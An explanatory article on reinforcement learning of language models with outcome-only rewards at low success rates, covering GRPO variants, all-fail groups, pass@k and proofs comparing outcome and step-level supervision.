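# Outcome-only rewards at low success rates in reinforcement learning of language models, and what step-level rewards add

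## How language models are trained on outcome rewards, and where step scores enter

Reinforcement learning from outcome rewards trains a language model by having it attempt problems and scoring only the end result. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to imitate existing text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts them. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make text like the high-scoring attempts more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. One complete response sampled from it is called a rollout.

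In mathematics and programming, the grade usually comes from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave a reward of 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. An outcome reward like this is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it doesn't show where a solution went right or wrong, and when the model almost never succeeds, nearly every reward is 0. Step-level rewards grade the intermediate work, which could help with both problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude from existing comparisons that step scores often help in choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage during reinforcement learning is less clear.

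### One training iteration

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes a training loop in which the trainer samples a group of rollouts from the current policy on the same prompt, such as a maths problem, and a verifier marks each one. If the group has G = 8 rollouts and two are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. A training rule converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than a reference value. The optimiser then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six wrong ones, and the next batch is sampled from the slightly altered policy. This update depends on the group containing both right and wrong answers, because if all eight are wrong (an all-fail group), there is nothing to compare.

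The formula behind the update is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability of token $a_t$ after the text so far, $s_t$. The expectation is over rollouts sampled from the policy. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) splits the expression into two parts. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely, and the advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. The verifier can be any program, because computing the gradient requires differentiating the policy's log-probabilities but not the reward. The sum contains only tokens that the policy sampled,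 so a correct solution that never appears in a rollout contributes nothing, even if the policy came close to writing it.

The simplest choice for $A_t$ is the rollout's raw reward, which gives the right direction on average but with a lot of noise. On a problem that the policy solves nine times in ten, training on raw rewards raises the probability of nine rollouts in ten at full weight, including any accidental phrasing in them. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 gives each success a weight of 0.1 and each rare failure a weight of −0.9, which is much closer to how informative each outcome is.

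The subtraction costs nothing on average, and the proof, which Liu, Chen and colleagues write out, takes one line. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the token sampled,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

A group's mean reward does not quite meet the condition, because it includes each rollout's own reward, but this is harmless. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the mean reward of a group of G rollouts gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the advantage one would get by subtracting the mean reward of only the other rollouts. For a group of eight, this factor is 7/8, which has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

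### GRPO, PPO and Dr. GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the group mean as its baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With two successes in eight rollouts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* in early 2024. By mid-2026, Bay and Yearick called it the workhorse of reasoning training with verifiable rewards.

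Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value model used in an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, this second network predicts at every token how much reward is still to come, and the prediction serves as the baseline, so each token can receive its own advantage. Shao, Wang and colleagues gave two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, which adds memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at each token when only the last token carries a reward. GRPO keeps PPO's safeguard against overly large updates. The safeguard compares a token's new probability with its probability at sampling time, and sets the token's gradient to zero once the ratio has moved past a fixed margin in the intended direction.

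Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), from Liu, Chen and colleagues, removes the division by the standard deviation. It also removes a division by response length, which had favoured long wrong answers by reducing their penalty per token. In their runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrong answers became substantially shorter after the change.

The standard deviation matters more for rare successes. It is small when a group is nearly unanimous, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that dividing by it inflates the advantages in a group split seven to one. The single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO and +0.875 under Dr. GRPO. Evenly split groups still have the most weight in training under both methods, because Bay and Yearick prove that the multiplier on the whole group's update equals the standard deviation under GRPO and its square under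 Dr. GRPO. A group with one success in eight has about 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Lambert points out that Dr. GRPO's correction has a drawback, since a problem that just one sample solves may be exactly the one worth learning from.

The choice of variant made little difference in one small test. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared variants on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a model with one billion parameters. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% on two random seeds, while a standard run reached 52.6%. That gap is about the size of the difference between seeds. However, the model started at 18% accuracy, so the result has little bearing on problems that a model solves once in a thousand tries.

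GRPO and Dr. GRPO, unlike PPO, give every token in a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces the muddled steps in a correct rollout, and when one mistake in ten steps makes a rollout fail, it discourages the nine sound steps too. Sound steps appear more often in correct rollouts, so these errors average out, but only over many samples. Working out which parts of a rollout caused its result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as rollouts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical rollouts at around 500 tokens for grade-school problems and more than 10,000 for hard competition mathematics. In one reported software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, with a single reward for the whole task.

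### Measuring success: pass@1 and pass@k

The probability that one rollout on a prompt succeeds is pass@1. Measured before training, it is the base success rate, p. The probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds is pass@k, which for independent rollouts on one prompt equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Plugging an estimated p into that expression gives a biased answer, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed drawing a larger number n of rollouts, counting the c correct ones, and computing

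$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible k-sized subsets that contain at least one success. A benchmark score averages this over problems.

Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely. If 2 of 200 rollouts on a problem are correct, pass@1 is 1%, pass@8 is about 8% and pass@100 is about 75%. Training that draws 100 samples on this problem would therefore usually have a correct solution to learn from. Liu, Chen and colleagues used pass@8 to judge whether a base model was ready for reinforcement learning. They reasoned that a policy that cannot sample one correct solution gets no reward signal.

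Pass@k also helps show whether training has made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally or has brought new problems within reach. Shao, Wang and colleagues found that their training improved the accuracy of majority votes over many samples but not pass@k. They took this as a sign that training had made existing correct answers more frequent without adding fundamental ability.

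### Steps and the sources of their scores

A step is a piece of a rollout that someone has chosen to grade as a unit, since rollouts have no natural step boundaries. In a written solution, a step is often a line or paragraph; in a formal proof, it is a single command; and in an agent's work, it is one turn of action and response. Liu, Xu and colleagues list methods that merge neighbouring steps or cut the text according to the model's confidence, and they treat the choice of boundaries as a design problem in its own right. A step-level reward, also called a process reward or dense reward, is a reward for a single step. A process reward model (PRM) is a learned model that supplies this reward by scoring the current step, given the problem and the earlier steps.

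The scores themselves come from several places:

- Human annotators can mark each step as right or wrong, which is slow work: PRM800K, the most widely used set of this kind, took 800,000 step labels to cover about 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (2025).
- Sampled continuations need no annotator: a model finishes the solution many times from the end of a given step, and the step's score depends on how many of those finishes reach the right answer, the approach that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes to Math-Shepherd.
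- Log-probability ratios come from a model trained on outcome labels, with each step scored by how much more probable that model makes it than a frozen reference model does, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
- A judging model can read the steps and grade them, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) turns such a judge's probabilities into training data for a PRM without any step labels or known answers.
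- Formal checkers test each step by rule, as in the work of Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, where the proof assistant Lean reports which commands in a proof are sound and where the first error lies.

Human annotators and Lean assess whether a step is correct, while continuations estimate whether it leads to success. Liu, Xu and colleagues stress that a logically correct step need not raise the chance of a right answer. For example, a true identity may not help solve the problem. A step that contains an error can also score well under continuation sampling if later steps tend to correct it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection to the method, and also objects to the massive number of rollouts it requires.

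For a policy that rarely succeeds, it matters more whether a step score uses information beyond the policy's own successes. Outcome-derived step scores rely only on graded samples from the policy, either by measuring how often its continuations succeed or by learning log-probability ratios from its rollouts. Externally informed step scores draw on another source, such as human labels, a reference solution, a proof checker or a stronger model. These sources can be unreliable. Shao, Wang and colleagues put the share of wrong annotations in PRM800K at roughly 20%, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that on very hard problems annotators may mark down valid reasoning that they cannot follow.

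### From step scores to token advantages

The optimiser needs one advantage per token, so a rule has to convert the step scores. Shao, Wang and colleagues supplied an early one as a variant of GRPO. A PRM scores every step of every rollout in the group. The trainer pools all these scores, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps in the same rollout:

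$$\hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{j:\ \text{step } j \text{ ends at or after } t}\frac{r_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(\mathbf R)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf R)}$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step j in rollout i and $\mathbf R$ is the pool.

A toy group of two rollouts illustrates this. Each has three steps and a wrong final answer, so outcome rewards would give both an advantage of zero. Suppose the PRM scores the steps 1, 1, 0 in rollout A and 1, 0, 0 in rollout B. The pooled mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the normalised scores are +1, +1, −1 and +1, −1, −1. Summing from each step to the end gives advantages of +1, 0, −1 for A and −1, −2, −1 for B. The rollouts now provide a training signal, and B's second step, where the reasoning first went wrong, gets the most negative advantage. But B's first step is also discouraged, despite its PRM score of 1, because its advantage includes the negative scores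 of the later steps. If both rollouts had opened with the same sentence, the opposing updates to its probability would roughly cancel.

Shao, Wang and colleagues ran GRPO with 64 rollouts per question. Even their outcome-only variant took its rewards from a learned model, whereas most later work takes them directly from an answer checker. Kim and Yun convert their scores differently. They keep the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole proof and add a second term on the first token of each proof command. This term is the command's score minus the group's mean outcome reward. In a failed proof, every command from the first error onwards counts as an error. They also found that summing rewards over later steps made training unstable.

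### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether step-level rewards are worth adding. Proofs can establish how many samples learning needs, but only for idealised policies that partly resemble real language models. Controlled experiments change the reward and hold the rest fixed, so they can identify causes, but most use small models and few repeats. In one configuration tested in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, results from two random seeds differed by a factor of seven. Stress tests of step-scoring models matter because, as Zhang argues, a PRM's or judge's score is only a proxy for a step's real contribution until someone has calibrated it against actual continuations or interventions. A stress test can expose a flaw in the score without showing how often training would exploit it. Reports of large training runs come closest to current practice, but they seldom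 isolate the effect of a single component.

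## The arithmetic of an update when few samples succeed

When all G rollouts in a GRPO group fail, the mean reward is 0, so every reward minus the mean is also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, but implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so each advantage is 0 rather than undefined. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) work through this calculation in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and conclude that the prompt provides no training signal from reward. If the trainer also penalises drift from the original model, that penalty still applies, but it carries no information about the task. A group in which every rollout succeeds also provides no signal from reward, because every reward again equals the mean.

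### How often a group gives no signal

The rollouts are independent draws from the same policy, so on a prompt with success rate p, all G fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all G succeed with probability $p^G$. The group gives no signal with probability

$$D(p,G)=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

On a hard prompt $p^G$ is negligible, which leaves the all-fail probability:

| Success rate p | All-fail probability, G = 8 | All-fail probability, G = 64 |
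|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% |

Increasing the group size G from 8 to 64 gives almost every group at least one success when p = 0.1, but still leaves most groups without one when p = 0.001. When p is far below 1/G, the chance of at least one success is close to Gp, so a group eight times as large is about eight times as likely to contain one. At p = 0.001, the trainer therefore needs roughly 1,000 rollouts for each group that contains a success, with either group size.

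Long tasks can easily have success rates this low. If a problem needs 20 correct steps and a policy gets each one right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, then p = 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008, or one success in about 1,250 rollouts. More than 99% of groups of eight rollouts and about 95% of groups of 64 contain no success. A batch of 256 such prompts with eight rollouts each (2,048 rollouts) has, on average, fewer than two groups that contain both a success and a failure, and about one batch in five has none.

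This policy still gets 14 of the 20 steps right on average. Doubling the task to 40 steps would raise the average to about 1.6 million rollouts per success. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated long task that took more than 12 million samples to produce one success. Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because real policies recover from some mistakes and may fail one particular step almost every time.

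### Why the average success rate misleads

A training set mixes easy and hard prompts, and its average success rate gives too rosy a forecast of how many groups will be useful. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, show this with Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex (upward-curving) function is at least the function's value at the average. The no-signal probability is convex in p, because its second derivative is never negative for G ≥ 2:

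$$\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial p^2}=G(G-1)\left[p^{G-2}+(1-p)^{G-2}\right]\ge 0.$$

Hence $\mathbb{E}[D(p,G)]\ge D(\mathbb{E}[p],G)$, where the expectation runs over prompts. The all-fail term alone is convex too, so the same holds for all-fail groups.

Estimating the share of groups that lack a signal from the average success rate can give a figure that is far too low. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, so the average success rate is 0.5. If every prompt had a success rate of 0.5, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would lack a signal, but here 92% do.

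With pairs of rollouts on grade-school problems, Nie and colleagues put the no-signal rate at 90%, while the average success rate predicts 56%. The 90% is probably too high. They found no successes on 57.5% of prompts and no failures on 22.5%, which suggests a rate nearer 80%, still far above 56%. The 90% fits their other numbers only if the prompts with mixed results all had estimated success rates near one half, which is what estimates from two rollouts would give. Using such noisy estimates in a convex formula inflates the result, again by Jensen's inequality.

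Training can widen the spread of success rates across prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) found that GRPO pushed the rates of individual prompts towards 0 and 1.

### A small gradient and a poor sample of it

Even with unlimited rollouts, the policy would learn slowly from a prompt with a tiny p, because the true gradient is itself small. The average reward on the prompt is p, the total probability of all correct responses. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

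$$\nabla_\theta p=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\ \text{correct}\big].$$

The expectation on the right is the average log-probability gradient of successful rollouts, which is the direction that makes correct responses more likely. If each token's gradient is bounded, this average grows at most linearly with rollout length, while p can fall exponentially. The true gradient therefore shrinks with p. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change this, because it leaves the average update the same.

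Rescaling the advantages does change the average update. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, consider every rule that sets a rollout's weight from its own reward and the number of successes among the others. The average update is then always $\kappa(p)\nabla p$, for some function κ that depends on the rule. Such a rule climbs a rescaled version of p:

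| Rule | What it climbs | Multiplier on ∇p |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward, with or without a baseline | p | 1 |
| GRPO with very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1−p)) |
| Average over successful rollouts only | log p | 1/p |

With the GRPO multiplier, the update still vanishes as p goes to 0, but only like √p. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a separate derivation. With the multiplier 1/p, the factor p cancels. The shrinking therefore comes from the objective, and a different weighting can in principle remove it.

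In practice, groups are finite, and a weight can only multiply the samples in a group. As p goes to 0, Davis and Recht's general formula gives GRPO a multiplier of √(G−1), where G is the group size. For groups of eight, the multiplier is 2.65 in this limit, whereas the large-group formula gives about 32 at p = 0.001.

The log objective has the same problem. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, analysed MaxRL, Tajwar and colleagues' method for targeting log p. With N rollouts, its average update is only $1-(1-p)^{N-1}$ times the gradient of log p. At p = 0.001 and eight rollouts, this factor is 0.7%. Dividing by it would correct the average, but Chen and colleagues point out that the share of empty groups would stay the same and the variance of the update would be multiplied by the inverse square of the factor, which is more than 20,000 here.

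Sampling also makes the non-empty groups noisy. The signal-to-noise ratio measures the size of the average update relative to its random variation. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that, for a single rollout weighted by its raw reward, the average contribution along any direction is at most √p times the root-mean-square contribution. Averaging G rollouts improves the ratio by √G, to roughly √(Gp) at best. In the 20-step example, the ratio is at best about 0.08 for a group of eight, and getting it near 1 takes around 1,250 rollouts. For a chain of n steps, each right with probability q, Fu and colleagues find that the ratio falls as $q^{n/2}$, which is also the square root of the success rate.

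*SPEED-RL* (2025) explains that as the signal-to-noise ratio approaches zero, the expected improvement from a single update becomes negligible. Raising the learning rate does not help, because it scales the signal and the noise by the same factor.

An image-classification experiment by Tajwar and colleagues shows that the objective alone can be the bottleneck. A classifier sampled a label for each image and got a reward of 1 if the label was right. Starting from low success rates, plain policy-gradient training made no meaningful progress, even with a very high number of samples per image, because the standard objective gave the successes too little weight. With the same kind of samples, MaxRL divides by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts. It improved steadily and, as the number of samples grew, approached ordinary supervised training on the correct labels. But when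 a group contains no success, MaxRL's update is also zero.

### What a single success is worth

On a very hard prompt, nearly every group with any signal has exactly one success. Its mean reward is 1/G and its population standard deviation is √(G−1)/G, so GRPO's advantages are

$$\hat A_{\text{success}}=\frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1},\qquad \hat A_{\text{failure}}=\frac{-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}.$$

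When one sample in a group of G = 8 succeeds, the success gets a weight of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. For G = 64, the weights are +7.94 and −0.13. Some software computes the standard deviation with G−1 in place of G, as Nie and colleagues did. This lowers the success's weight in a group of eight to +2.47. With k successes and the standard deviation computed with G, the weights are $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for each success and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for each failure. These are the finite-group counterpart of a formula in p that Mroueh (2025) derived in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

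In an evenly split group every weight is +1 or −1, while a lone success in a group of eight has a weight of 2.65. This larger weight doesn't make the whole update large, because the trainer averages over the group. The log-probability gradient of the lone success is multiplied by 2.65/8 = 0.33, or by 7.94/64 = 0.12 if it is the only success in a group of 64.

The weight amplifies one particular rollout. The update moves the policy towards the lone success and away from the average of the failures. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes that this averaging smooths out the quirks of the seven failures but not those of the success. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a detour or an odd phrase in the success gets the same +2.65 as the step that solved the problem.

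In the 20-step example, the 14 or so sound steps in a typical failed rollout get −0.38 each. Ignoring failed rollouts can be unsafe too. *HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model collapsed into guesses averaging 16 tokens when failures had zero weight.

A lone success may also be a lucky guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split the success rate into

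$$p=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g,$$

where $p_r$ is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning and $p_g$ the probability of hitting it some other way. They sorted a training set of about 7,400 competition problems by the form of the answer. In 24% of them the answer was a whole number between −10 and 10, which a uniform guess over that range hits 4.8% of the time. Another 23% had whole-number answers within ±100, for a hit rate of 0.5%.

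These rates can exceed $p_r$ when $p_r$ is tiny. If the policy reasons its way to the answer once in 1,000 tries and guesses correctly 0.5% of the time, about five in six of its successes are guesses. If it guesses correctly 4.8% of the time, 98% are. Real models don't guess uniformly, so the true shares could be higher or lower, but the share of successes that are guesses tends to rise as genuine solutions become rarer. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the largest weights to the groups where a success is least trustworthy.

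Wang and colleagues explain that PPO-style clipping hardly helps, because it limits how far a token's probability moves but not the size of the advantage. Dr. GRPO also reinforces the lucky guess, but less strongly. Guessing rarely works on problems with open-ended answers, so a large weight on a rare success is useful there.

### Penalising every failure

If all-fail groups are the problem, an obvious remedy is to stop comparing rollouts with the group mean. Nie and colleagues propose the advantage A = 2r − 1, which gives +1 to each correct rollout and −1 to each wrong one whatever the rest of the group did. An all-fail group then lowers the probability of everything in it. The average update is

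$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2r-1)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=2\nabla_\theta p-0.$$

This is twice the ordinary gradient, so it still contains the factor p and vanishes as p goes to 0.

All-fail groups occur with probability $(1-p)^G$. The average log-probability gradient of a wrong rollout is $\nabla\log(1-p)=-\nabla p/(1-p)$, and the advantage of −1 flips its sign. All-fail groups therefore contribute $(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla p$ to the expected update. Nie and colleagues correctly observe that this points in the direction that raises pass@G. For small p it supplies about half of the total update, but the total also shrinks toward zero as p does.

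Lowering the probability of one wrong response raises the probability of all the others, and nearly all of those are also wrong. Averaged over many all-fail groups, the updates therefore almost cancel, and they cancel exactly when the success rate p is 0.

In any single group they don't cancel, so the update is full size but almost all noise. If correct and wrong rollouts have log-probability gradients of similar length, the signal-to-noise ratio of one rollout is at best about 2p with the advantage 2r − 1, compared with √p with raw rewards. In the 20-step example, that is 0.0016 compared with 0.028, and bringing the ratio near 1 would take nearly 400,000 rollouts instead of 1,250. The advantage equals 2(r − 0.5), so its baseline is fixed at 0.5, which suits a prompt that the policy solves half the time but not one it almost never solves.

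The proposal can still help at moderate success rates, and Nie and colleagues report large gains with groups of four on grade-school problems. Their weakest model, which started at 17.4% accuracy, gained nothing, which they attribute to near-zero success rates on most prompts. Davis and Recht argue more generally that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the policy gradient will get training started.

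Even when all the final answers in a group get the same reward, the rollouts may differ in which steps are correct. In the 20-step example, only 0.6% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong final answers, but 94% contain both right and wrong first steps.

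## What proofs say about the cost of learning from outcomes and from steps

Step rewards can distinguish such rollouts, and theorists have studied how much this reduces the number of samples needed for learning. Some prove that, as responses get longer, learning from outcome rewards can take exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards. Others prove that the two are nearly equivalent, assuming data or tasks in which informative attempts are easy to find. These results are compatible because the exponential gaps include the samples needed to find informative attempts.

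### Searching with and without step checks

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified language model. Every prompt x has exactly one correct response y\*, which is N tokens long, with k options for each token. The outcome reward is 1 if the whole response matches y\*. The step reward, available after every token, is 1 if the response so far matches the beginning of y\*.

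With N = k = 10, a policy that guesses uniformly needs 10 billion whole responses on average before one earns an outcome reward. If a verifier confirms each correct token as it appears, the policy can keep the confirmed part and guess only the next token. That takes ten guesses per position, or 100 in total. Without checks the difficulties of the steps multiply, and with checks they add up:

| Task | Whole responses per success, outcome reward only | Single-step guesses, every step checked |
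|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, 10 options each, uniform guessing | 10 billion | 100 |
| 20 steps, each right 70% of the time | 1,250 | 29 |
| 40 steps, each right 70% of the time | 1.6 million | 57 |
| 128 tokens, 32 options each, uniform guessing | about 5 × 10¹⁹² | 4,096 |

### The base-model barrier

A base model usually does far better than uniform guessing, so the amount of training it needs depends on the probability α that it already assigns to y\*. Since y\* is the only correct response, α equals the base success rate p.

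The proofs assume that the model scores each candidate token by a weighted sum of fixed features, and that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token above every alternative by at least a margin γ. Under these assumptions, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that a version of the policy gradient can raise the success rate on prompts with base success rate α to 1 − ε using roughly $(1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ reward queries (calls to the verifier). The 1/α term matches the earlier estimate of about 1/p rollouts per success. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu add that no choice of advantage improves this scaling without further assumptions, so a better baseline would not help.

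To get from single prompts to a whole training set, they define the likelihood quantile of a base model q:

$$\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\big\{\alpha:\ \Pr_x\big[q(y^*(x)\mid x)\le\alpha\big]\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

To find the likelihood quantile at ε, we rank the prompts by the base model's success rate, set aside the worst fraction ε, and take the lowest success rate among the rest. Suppose the model has a 1% success rate on each of 90% of the prompts, and succeeds once in 10 billion tries on each of the other 10%. At ε = 0.2, the quantile is 1%, because the harder prompts are all set aside. At ε = 0.05, it is 10⁻¹⁰, because half of the harder prompts remain.

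The number of reward queries needed for an average error of ε is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\min\left\{\frac{1}{\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)},\,k^N\right\}+\frac1\varepsilon\right).$$

In the example, cutting the error to 20% multiplies the number of queries by about 100, while cutting it to 5% multiplies it by 10 billion. The bound takes the minimum with $k^N$ because the learner can always fall back on uniform guessing. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe prompts on which the base model is hardly better than uniform guessing as lying outside its support. They also prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. For any learner that relies on outcome rewards, some problem of this kind requires that many queries, so the barrier isn't a weakness of one algorithm.

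Better pre-training does not remove this difficulty in the worst case. Any method needs about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples to produce a model whose likelihood quantile at ε is above $k^{-N}$. With slightly more examples than that, ordinary supervised training already reaches an error near ε, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to improve. Real base models are clearly not at this extreme, since outcome rewards alone greatly improved a small model in the grade-school test described earlier.

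With step rewards, the relevant quantity is the token-level likelihood quantile. It replaces the probability of the whole response with the probability of the hardest single token, given a correct beginning:

$$\mathcal Q^{\mathrm{TL}}_q(\varepsilon)=\sup\Big\{\alpha:\ \Pr_x\Big[\min_{i\le N}q\big(y^*_i\mid x,y^*_{1:i-1}\big)\le\alpha\Big]\le\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

For uniform guessing it is 1/k, however long the response. The query bound becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

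$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(N\min\left\{\frac{1}{\mathcal Q^{\mathrm{TL}}_q(\varepsilon)},\,k\right\}+\frac1\varepsilon\right),$$

so the worst case falls from $k^N$ to $Nk$.

The procedure behind this bound first samples a full response from the current policy. If the response is wrong, the procedure builds another one token by token. It draws half of the candidates for each token from the base model and half uniformly at random, and moves to the next token once the verifier confirms a candidate. It therefore searches from confirmed prefixes, whereas the step-reward variants of GRPO described earlier score finished rollouts.

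### The synthetic run

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also trained a small linear model of this kind, with N = 128 and k = 32, using ordinary sampling from the current policy without restarts. The prompts clustered around 32 centres. After supervised pre-training, the likelihood of the correct response was below 10⁻¹² at four of these centres. During 4,000 updates on outcome rewards, the average likelihood at these four stayed at zero and the overall test error levelled off. With step rewards, the average likelihood rose and the test error kept falling.

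The low success rate and the number of samples are almost enough to explain the flat line under outcome rewards. With 1,024 prompts per update, the run drew about 4.1 million responses, and roughly an eighth of them, or 512,000, would have been for the four hard centres. At a success rate of 10⁻¹², the chance of even one success among those is less than one in a million. It is more informative that successes on the other centres did not help, even though all 32 shared one set of weights.

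A model with a 10⁻¹² likelihood of producing the correct 128-token answer can still get a typical token right about 80% of the time, so it could still receive step rewards. These rewards were also free of errors and relied on outside information, because the verifier compared every prefix with the known answer.

The same paper also looks for the barrier in a real model, but the evidence is weaker. It compares Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 competition problems, using 64 samples per problem. Post-training raised the likelihood quantile for most values of ε, but for small ε both models' estimates were zero. A problem with a 1% success rate yields no success in 64 samples about half the time, so an estimate of zero could mean that the model cannot solve the problem or that it solves it only rarely.

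### When outcomes are nearly as good as steps

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider a fixed data set of rollouts from an existing policy. Outcome supervision gives only the total reward of each rollout, while process supervision gives the reward of every step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that if the data have good coverage, learning from outcome supervision is statistically no harder than learning from process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps H.

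Coverage measures how well the data represent what another policy would do. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy π reaches state s and takes action a there, where a state is the situation before a step and an action is the step taken. State-action coverage is the largest ratio between the new policy π and the policy μ that collected the data:

$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}=\max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^\mu(s,a)}.$$

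Trajectory coverage takes the same ratio for entire rollouts. A smaller ratio means better coverage, and the state-action and trajectory ratios can differ exponentially. For example, suppose a form has ten yes/no questions, and the state is just the number of the current question. The answers in the data were chosen by coin flips, while the new policy always answers yes. The new policy therefore always produces the same rollout, which has probability 1/1,024 in the data, so the trajectory ratio is 1,024. At each question, the new policy answers yes with probability 1, compared with 1/2 in the data, so the state-action ratio is only 2.

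Step rewards can then come from a regression on totals. The learner looks for a step-reward function r whose sums match the observed totals R:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^H r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2.$$

If each yes on the form adds an unknown amount to the total, each completed form gives one equation in ten unknowns. A few dozen random forms are more than enough to find all ten amounts, even if none of them has the best combination of answers.

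In general the regression need not recover each step's reward. It may overrate one step and underrate another, so that the errors cancel in the sum. Jia and colleagues show that such errors do little harm:

1. Given the current state, what came before it does not affect what comes after. If the errors before a frequently visited state varied a lot, the total error on the data would vary too, and the regression would have fitted badly. The errors before and after such a state must therefore be stable.
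2. States where this fails are rare in the data, so a new policy visits them at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ times as often.
3. A rollout that passes only through stable states has a small total error.

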